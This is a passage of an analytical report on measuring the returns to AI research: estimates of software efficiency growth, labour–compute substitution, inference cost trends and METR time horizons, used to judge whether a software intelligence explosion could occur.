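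- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- Its staff grew at a rate of about 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.

They gave compute a weight of 0.67 and staff the remaining 0.33. They used a software growth rate of 1.1, which means the training compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year.

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The weights come from OpenAI's budget. A company that minimises its costs moves money between staff and compute until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that an input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which total research input rises when the company buys 1% more of that input. If the managers have misjudged the mix, the shares still reflect what they believe about the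 value of each input.

OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the two combined. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, added share-based pay and used a broader definition of research spending. Their figure of 0.67 for compute's share is the average of these two percentages.

An r of 0.96 is slightly below the threshold, and it holds only if compute keeps growing along with labour. If compute is fixed and σ is 1, only labour's one-third share of r remains, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to their paper-count estimates, which brings all the central values below 1. Even the top of the interval for language models falls to about 1.1.

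The size of this cut depends on compute's share, which is quite uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. If the other $4.5 billion all counts as research compute, its share against $700 million of salaries is 87%. That's probably too high, since salaries leave out share-based pay, but it shows how much depends on the accounting:

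| Compute's share of research spending | r when both inputs grow | What remains with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The share hardly affects r, because OpenAI's staff and compute both grew fast. But it changes the figure that matters for a software intelligence explosion by more than a factor of three.

The calculation also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. If progress was speeding up, the ratio of growth rates understates r. For example, if the pace rose by about 20% a year, then with β = 1 the true r would be about 0.17 higher than the ratio, and with β = 0.3 it would be almost 0.6 higher. Ho and Whitfill think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused such an acceleration.

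### How fast training efficiency improves

The most uncertain number in the calculation is the 1.1 for software progress. In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI collected the published estimates of how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability:

| Study | Annual efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
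| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |

Researchers have two ways of producing such figures. The first is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly their training compute fell. There are usually only a few models at any one level, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, a fivefold gain a month becomes 5 to the power of 12, or more than 200-million-fold.

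The alternative is to fit a statistical model that predicts capability from compute and release date. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time, which isn't true. Whitfill argues that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

The two approaches share some problems. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use after the main training run, so the estimates miss much of the recent progress in reasoning. Companies also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the large one, so the small model looks more efficient than it is.

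Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Here is what that range does to r if Ho and Whitfill's figures for research input stay the same:

| Annual efficiency gain | r when both inputs grow | What remains with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Whether compute grows or stays fixed matters more than any plausible error in OpenAI's headcount. Epoch AI's best guess is that r is comfortably above 1 when both inputs grow, but below 1 when compute is fixed.

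Assuming a tenfold rather than a threefold gain can also reverse a conclusion about the present. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much extra research a developer must get from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index before progress accelerates without more staff or chips. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 index points, so the developer must get 15% more research from each point.

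To compare this with reality, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. A more believable twofold gain gives 4.4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

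A higher efficiency estimate doesn't necessarily mean a higher r, because some of the gain may depend on larger training runs. Small experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the measured improvement came from two changes that help more as training compute grows. If so, part of the gain attributed to research actually came from bigger clusters, and that part would stop when the clusters stop growing. Davidson and Houlden made a hardware adjustment to try to address the same problem, and it cut their r by almost half.

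Epoch AI's review also gives a large role to better training data, which may depend less on scale. Developers have made models more capable over the past year without using much more training compute, which fits this explanation. The review concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though compute bottlenecks aren't strong enough to rule it out.

Some errors also go in the other direction. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, and that a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. They also note that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and inference efficiency.

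### Wages, compute prices and σ

All the fixed-compute figures above assume σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four developers: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their regressions use 27 company-year observations, two more than these date ranges contain.

The method relies on prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company uses more compute per employee, and the size of the shift depends on how easily compute can replace labour:

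ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to compute prices, a company raises its compute per employee sixfold if σ is 2.58 and doesn't change the ratio if σ is 0. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the estimate.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When the input is frontier experiments (research compute divided by training compute) instead, the estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the strict bottleneck case.

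The same records can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages double and the price of compute falls by three-quarters. Research compute and the largest training run both grow a hundredfold, while staff grow fivefold.

- In terms of raw compute, labour has become 8 times as expensive relative to compute, and the company uses 20 times as much compute per employee. σ is ln 20 / ln 8, or about 1.4.
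- In terms of frontier experiments, each experiment needs 100 times as much compute and costs 25 times as much, which is 12.5 times as much relative to wages. The company runs a fifth as many per employee. σ is ln 5 / ln 12.5, or about 0.64.

In both calculations, spending on compute rises 2.5-fold relative to spending on staff. If the input is raw compute, the company has shifted its budget towards something that got cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace another. Frontier experiments got more expensive, so if they are the input, the company presumably spent a larger share of its budget on them because it couldn't do without them.

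So the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models, and Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether they do. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they added up the training compute of each company's models in each year and assumed research compute was always a third of this total, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

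As Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments identical for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier regression, which explains much of the very close fit (an R² of 0.98). The estimate of σ then depends only on how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute, and contains no independent information about experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence for a strict bottleneck, however small its standard error.

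The baseline estimate has a related weakness. Companies enlarged their training runs enormously over this period, partly because they found that larger runs produced better models and that investors would pay for them. The research-compute figures are training compute divided by three, so the regression attributes this growth to cheaper chips, which probably makes the estimate of σ too high.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods:

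| Variant | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently moves the baseline σ from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1. A σ just below 1 still leaves room for a fast takeoff, but that is a large drop for one change in how chip prices are calculated.

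The wage data are uneven as well. DeepMind's accounts cover 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's cover 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. The 27 observations are also far from independent, because the four companies buy similar chips, compete for many of the same people and all grew over the same few years. With only four companies, the usual correction for this tends to produce standard errors that are too small.

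### Research done elsewhere

A company's software improves partly because of research it didn't pay for. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that researchers borrowed from computer vision for language models. Counts of language papers or of OpenAI's staff leave out the work that produced these connections.

The effect on r depends on how fast the missing research grew. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. If, for example, half of the relevant input came from outside and grew at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, the same 1.1 of software progress would imply an r of 1.5 instead of 0.96. The correction should be much smaller if outside ideas are worth little until a company with a large cluster has found out which of them work at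 scale.

Counting papers from more fields doesn't solve the problem. Language models have borrowed from computer vision, but most computer vision papers have nothing to do with language models. Chan and colleagues note that leaving out neighbouring fields is harmless only if those fields grew at the same rate as the ones counted.

Companies also learn from each other. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) reasoned that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what works, and spend more of its budget on final training runs. They compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 9.6% of research and training compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

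MiniMax fits the prediction, and according to Anthropic it had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's figures are similar to OpenAI's. Both followers spend far more on experiments than on final runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that borrowed ideas don't remove the need for experiments. But a follower's efficiency gains still come partly from research the leader paid for, so estimating r from the follower's own inputs gives too high a figure. This bias may affect Whitfill and Wu's data, which include DeepSeek as one of four companies.

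### What companies have made public

Total compute is the best-documented input, at least for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Replacing the growth in spending with this rate in Ho and Whitfill's formula lowers r from 0.96 to 0.91.

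The figures for other developers are rougher. Epoch AI estimates, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo, that Anthropic had at least a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. It puts xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more chips than either, but they also use them for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses some to serve cloud customers.

Total compute also includes the chips that serve users, so it can grow at a different rate from experiment compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a newer dataset that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research and for inference. This is an improvement, but the figures are still outside estimates.

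The split within research and development is less clear. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents shown to investors that September, so they include projections for the last quarter. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research.

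The ratio of research compute to final training compute isn't stable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research and training budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who assumed a fixed ratio would have concluded that research compute fell between the two models.

Stock-market listings have produced some of the best spending data so far. MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI combined their accounts with press reports about Anthropic (in millions of dollars):

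| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

If compute and staff are the only two research inputs, compute's share is 75% at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and at least 59% at Anthropic. These shares are close to the range Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, which is mildly reassuring, although the compute figures include final training runs and the staff figures include people who do no research.

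Larger companies are now publishing filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, appeared on 26 October. Such filings contain audited accounts, but a company can report its total research spending without separating experiments from final training runs, or researchers from other staff.

### A better dataset

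Most of these problems would shrink if several developers kept the same records every quarter and shared them with outside analysts:

| Record, for each company and quarter | What it would improve |
|---|---|
| Staff by role and seniority, with researchers, engineers and others separate | Growth of research labour |
| Pay by role, including shares | Labour's share of spending; σ |
| Experiment compute, apart from final training runs and from serving users | Growth of research input; σ |
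| Compute spent on running AI for research | AI's contribution to research labour |
| Size of each experiment relative to the largest training run | Which version of σ is right |
| Price actually paid for compute | σ |
| Least training compute needed to reach fixed capability levels | Growth of software efficiency |

Running AI for research once took too little compute to matter. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend on this, so they left it out when they set r at 1. Future estimates can't leave it out, because that would understate growth in research input and overstate r.

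The efficiency record needs the most care. Each developer would choose a few capability levels, keep the tests secret from the people training the models, and record the smallest training run that reached each level. The record should include the compute used after the main training run, and the compute of any larger model whose outputs served as training data. It should cover training runs at several scales. If efficiency improves threefold a year in small runs and tenfold in large ones, some of the progress depends on growing compute, and r on a fixed stock of chips is lower than the headline figure.

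Five companies reporting quarterly for three years would provide 60 rows, compared with 27 now. That alone wouldn't be enough to estimate σ reliably, since all five would probably still be growing at the same time. Analysts would have to compare companies within the same quarter, for instance one whose chips arrived late with one whose chips arrived on time. Monthly figures would help, because a company can reassign compute within weeks but takes months to hire.

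Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive, and developers would object to releasing them. A developer could instead publish each series as an index, with the first quarter set to 100, together with the shares of spending. This would hide how many chips or researchers the company has, but analysts could still estimate both r and σ, because r depends only on growth rates and spending shares, and a regression with a separate constant for each company uses only changes over time.

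## Price and usage records of inference efficiency

Inference efficiency determines how many copies of an AI researcher a developer can run on its chips, while training efficiency determines how much compute it needs to build one. Prices are the main public evidence on inference efficiency, because companies publish them and they are somewhat related to the compute used to run the AI.

The number of AI workers is hard to estimate even when the number of chips is known. Jason Li estimates that memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if the agents used frontier models (listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper limit at nearly 2 billion with cheap models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that the same chips can run fewer copies if new models perform better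 only by using more compute on each task.

A tenfold gain in efficiency can make AI workers faster or more numerous, depending on where it comes from. If a new model solves a task with a tenth of the text, each copy finishes in about a tenth of the time. If engineers get each chip to serve ten times as many requests at once, ten times as many copies can work at the same speed as before. Faster workers are probably worth more than extra workers, because the takeoff equations use λ to discount parallel work.

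### When cheaper AI workers add little

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 AI workers, each as productive as a person on the tasks it can do. If the compute needed per task falls tenfold, the same chips can run 10,000 AI workers. If it falls tenfold again, they can run 100,000.

How much this helps depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, α. If people and AI each do the tasks they are needed for, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research output is

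R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

where X is the number of AI workers and L the number of people. When there are too few AI workers to cover all the tasks they could do, people help with those tasks and output is simply L + X. Here is the output, measured in human researchers working without AI:

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1,000 AI workers | 10,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
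| 90% | 2,000 | 11,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 11,000 | 101,000 | 10 million |

If AI can do half of the tasks, the first tenfold fall in cost raises output 1.8-fold and the second adds only 9%, because by then people are working only on the other half, where more AI workers can't help. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the second fall adds more output than the first.

The first column shows the opposite problem. With 1,000 AI workers, output is the same whether AI can do half of the tasks or nearly all of them, because there aren't enough AI workers to take over the rest.

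### Two conditions for acceleration

The formula comes from a model by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Most takeoff models let enough weak researchers substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives AI progress two separate effects:

ν = c · A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

A is the level of AI technology, as in the earlier research equation. ν is the research input that a unit of compute supplies on tasks AI can already do. When A rises by 1%, ν rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The model holds both elasticities constant.

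Tasks are complements, which means that σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. However many AI workers there are, output can't exceed L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), which gives the last column of the table above. Progress on fixed chips and with a fixed human staff keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

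The first expression is r, applied to inference efficiency. It is the number of times the AI workforce doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The second is the number of times the ceiling on output doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines the pace, so a very high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

When AI gets better at a task it could already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency rather than capability, assuming that doing a task brilliantly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. Research taste beyond the human level would therefore also count as efficiency, and the model leaves out takeoffs driven by taste.

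To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of inference efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, based on the growth of time horizons. That estimate depends on how research work is spread across short and long tasks, which Tadepalli infers from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Even the lowest value in the range for this input gives capability returns of about 1.4.

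In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, both conditions held 49% of the time, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration happens, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

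The 0.92 is a weighted average, with half the weight on an estimate from inference prices, 1.17, and the rest on three estimates of training efficiency that range from 0.09 to 0.99. With the price estimate alone, efficiency returns would be 1.36. If the 0.92 were kept but research input also included experiment compute, research input would grow at a rate of about 1.15, and efficiency returns would be 0.80. The model leaves out experiment compute, so even a confident estimate of returns above 1 wouldn't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop a takeoff.

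### How fast fixed capability gets cheaper

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in February 2025, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). This 600-fold fall works out at about fourfold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also a far better model, so researchers have to hold capability constant to measure efficiency.

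Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how fast prices fall by choosing a benchmark score, finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitting a trend to the prices. Across six benchmarks and various scores, the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It fell 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The fastest trends cover short periods. The trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the same questions is based on four prices within eight months, which fell from $6 to $0.18 per million tokens.

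Epoch AI left out reasoning models, whose long answers would have made prices per token misleading. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) instead used the cost of answering a question. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

In a popular example from that work, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question in January 2025, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

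*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell, using models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost is the number of tokens a model used on the benchmark multiplied by their price. The estimates use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a benchmark of real software problems, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval includes no improvement.

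*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower trend. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and estimated how the price per token varies with capability across the whole market, much as statisticians adjust computer prices for faster processors. At constant capability, prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but they didn't fall in the last six months of that period.

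The slow result doesn't refute the fast ones, because Zhu averages over all models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model at each level. The cheapest model is closer to what a developer would choose for millions of AI workers. Zhu also couldn't establish any fall in the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, and most of the token counts came from a later date than the prices.

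The last column below shows the efficiency returns each trend would imply in Tadepalli's model, after removing a 30% annual fall in hardware costs and treating everything else as better algorithms:

| Source | Period | What it tracks | Annual fall | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Three years to early 2025 | Lowest token price at a fixed score | 50-fold (median) | 4.1 |
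| Roodman | 2023–2026 | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | April 2024 – November 2025 | Cost of running the benchmark | 11.7-fold | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | April 2024 – November 2025 | Cost of running the benchmark | 5.3-fold | 1.5 |
| Zhu | January 2025 – July 2026 | Token price across the market | 1.7-fold | 0.2 |

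These values range from below 1 to above 1, and the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. Most of them are probably too high, because lower profit margins also reduce prices.

### Margins and hardware

A company can lower its price by cutting its profit margin, without using less compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Hosting companies compete to serve these models, so prices should stay close to costs. Cheaper hardware also lowers these prices, and they removed its effect using an estimate that computing costs fall 30% a year.

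| Annual factor | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Gap between all models and open-weight models | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The two algorithmic figures agree well, but their 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. When the sample includes every open-weight model, even those that improved on neither price nor score, the figure for science questions drops to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. The restricted sample is more relevant because a developer wouldn't use those extra models for research.

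The gap between open and closed models may not be all profit margin. If leading companies keep some of their best efficiency methods secret, part of the gap comes from real progress, and the threefold figure is too low for those companies. Epoch AI didn't find clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the earlier price falls.

The hardware adjustment might be too small. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, a difference of a factor of about 1.8. If that difference came entirely from chips better suited to running agents, and the same was true in 2024 and 2025, the algorithmic gain on science questions would shrink from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and efficiency returns would be about 0.7.

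For a company's own research, the relevant figure is the cost of running the AI. List prices are a poor guide to this cost because large customers get unpublished discounts.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls to a fifth but the model's reasoning uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

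Meta's Muse Spark models are a recent example. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, estimated in July that version 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. In September, version 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, although token prices had not changed. It also scored ten points higher, so customers were paying more for a better model.

Token prices also don't fully reflect differences in cost per task between models released at about the same time. Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has the same token prices as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and the same index score of 36. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Ember costs $0.14 per task and Haiku $0.41. Muse Wonder, a larger Meta model, scores eight points higher and costs $6.95 per task, about fifty times as much as Ember.

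The index changes, so cost-per-task figures from different versions can't show a trend. Muse Spark 1.3, for example, scored 61 in September, and TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) reports that Meta listed the same model at 37 in November. A series of such figures would be very useful if the index stayed the same.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at any given time grew between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This matters for takeoff because the first AI model that can do a new research task is usually expensive to run. Tadepalli's takeoff model applies the same efficiency to every automated task, so it may overstate how many AI workers would be available for the most recently automated tasks.

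The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs will be a lasting burden, since developers pay them again with every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden might not last, because the cost of any given capability falls so fast. How long it lasts depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a new ability costs ten times too much for widespread use in research. If costs fall tenfold a year, the wait is one year. On a fixed stock of chips, only algorithmic progress lowers costs, and at 3.2-fold a year the wait is two years, unless AI has already sped up algorithmic research.

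Counting tokens instead of dollars removes the effect of profit margins but ignores how much compute each token takes. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) reports that o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of mathematics problems, and that GPT-5.2 got the same score in December with 5 million. A token from a larger model takes more compute, so if GPT-5.2 is the larger model, the saving in chip time could be much smaller than the saving in tokens.

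### Small models and flattering benchmarks

Developers can make inference cheaper by spending more on training. They train a small model for much longer than would be best for training costs alone, or train it on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). TrustList reports that Meta used a larger model, Muse Wonder Full, to train Ember. Developers can also make the opposite trade. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute.

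With a fixed number of chips, training a small model for longer leaves less compute for experiments and AI workers. The extra training can still be worthwhile, because the developer trains the model once and then runs it millions of times. But part of the measured efficiency gain comes from this extra training compute, which the developer can't keep increasing without more chips.

How much small models save also depends on the task. MIRI notes that larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks, while smaller ones do relatively better on easy tasks. Most price trends are based on short exam questions, so they may overstate how cheap AI research has become.

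Quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, has similar limits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory use to a quarter but leaves only a few bits to remove. The investment firm a16z was already unsure in 2024 how much further quantisation could go.

Two models with the same score may also have different abilities. Ember matches Haiku on the overall index but answers 21% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 35% for Haiku. Ember is better on one coding benchmark and worse on another. A company that switched to Ember to save money might find that it suited only some research tasks.

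Some scores are too high because developers trained on the test questions, or on material very like them. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models and found signs consistent with this in six. Excluding those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged. But under two of the three statistical treatments, it slowed the estimated fall in prices by 0.40 to 0.51 log points a year, when Zhu's main estimate of the fall was only 0.51. So an estimate of how fast capability gets cheaper can be badly wrong even if the ranking of models is right.

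How fast costs fall also depends on the level of capability. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Takeoff models need the rate at the level where AI does useful research, which could be far from the average over all levels.

### A fixed test, repeated every quarter

A better record would start with a few hundred AI research tasks of varying difficulty, each with a reliable way to check the result. The organisers would keep the tasks secret and run the best open-weight models on them every quarter, using the same rented chips. For each model they would record tokens, chip-hours and the success rate, and calculate

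chip-hours per success = chip-hours per attempt / success rate

If a model needs 2 chip-hours per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, each success takes 5 chip-hours. A year later, a new model might need 0.9 chip-hours per attempt and succeed 60% of the time. Each success would then take 1.5 chip-hours, a 3.3-fold improvement in efficiency. This calculation assumes that checking an answer takes little effort. Where people have to check the work, the organisers should also count the checkers' time and exclude models that fail most of the time.

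To separate software from hardware, they could also run old and new models on old and new chips. Suppose they got these chip-hours per success:

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 0.8 |

The new model is 3 times as efficient as the old one on the old chip and 3.75 times as efficient on the new chip. The gain may be larger on the new chip because the model's developers designed it for that chip. The threefold gain is the relevant one for a takeoff on existing hardware. Repeating the comparison with old and new serving software would show how much efficiency comes from running the same model with better software.

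The organisers should record the number of bits each model uses and its training compute, including that of any larger model it learned from. They should also track the cost of doing each task with AI from the first success onward, so that forecasters can see how long new abilities stay expensive.

Testing frontier models would be the costly part of maintaining the series. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on one reasoning benchmark, and they want evaluators to publish the resources they use alongside the scores. Retesting an old level of capability gets cheaper every quarter, so a small group could afford to maintain most of the series.

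Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and their hosts may lack the leading companies' serving methods. Those companies could therefore run the same tasks on their internal models and report chip-hours per success as an index. They should specify the chip and keep using it for the comparison, even after moving most of their work to newer chips.

No such test could show whether efficiency returns are slightly above or slightly below 1. In Tadepalli's calibration, that would require distinguishing a 2.5-fold annual gain from a 2.4-fold one. But the simulations use a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, and two years of quarterly results could probably rule out one end of it. Companies would also have to report how much research went into these gains, since the returns depend on both the gains and the research.

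## Tests of AI research skill and judgement

How much AI workers achieve depends on two skills, which the AI Futures Model treats separately. Research engineering means writing the code, running the experiment and getting it to work. This skill mostly determines when AI takes over a developer's coding, and research taste mostly determines how fast progress is after that.

Engineering is much easier to test than judgement, because a computer can check whether a program works and how fast it runs. Somebody has to run a rejected experiment to find out whether the researcher was right to reject it. Kwa suspects that coding ability and taste may be two ends of a single range, from small tasks to large ones. If so, engineering tests would start to measure taste as the tasks got longer. So far, though, AI does much better on engineering tests than on tests of judgement.

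### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon to express AI ability in human terms. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR applied it to a suite of 228 tasks related to software engineering. METR times several engineers, typically about four, on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times or too few successes, so it used an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task several times with the same instructions and automatic scoring, but the time they take doesn't count.

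The next step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises, is to fit a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success, p, from the human time t:

ln(p / (1−p)) = a − b · log₂ t

The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(a/b). If a is 3 and b is 0.6, with t in minutes, the horizon is 32 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 6.5 minutes. An agent with a 32-minute horizon is therefore unreliable on half-hour tasks.

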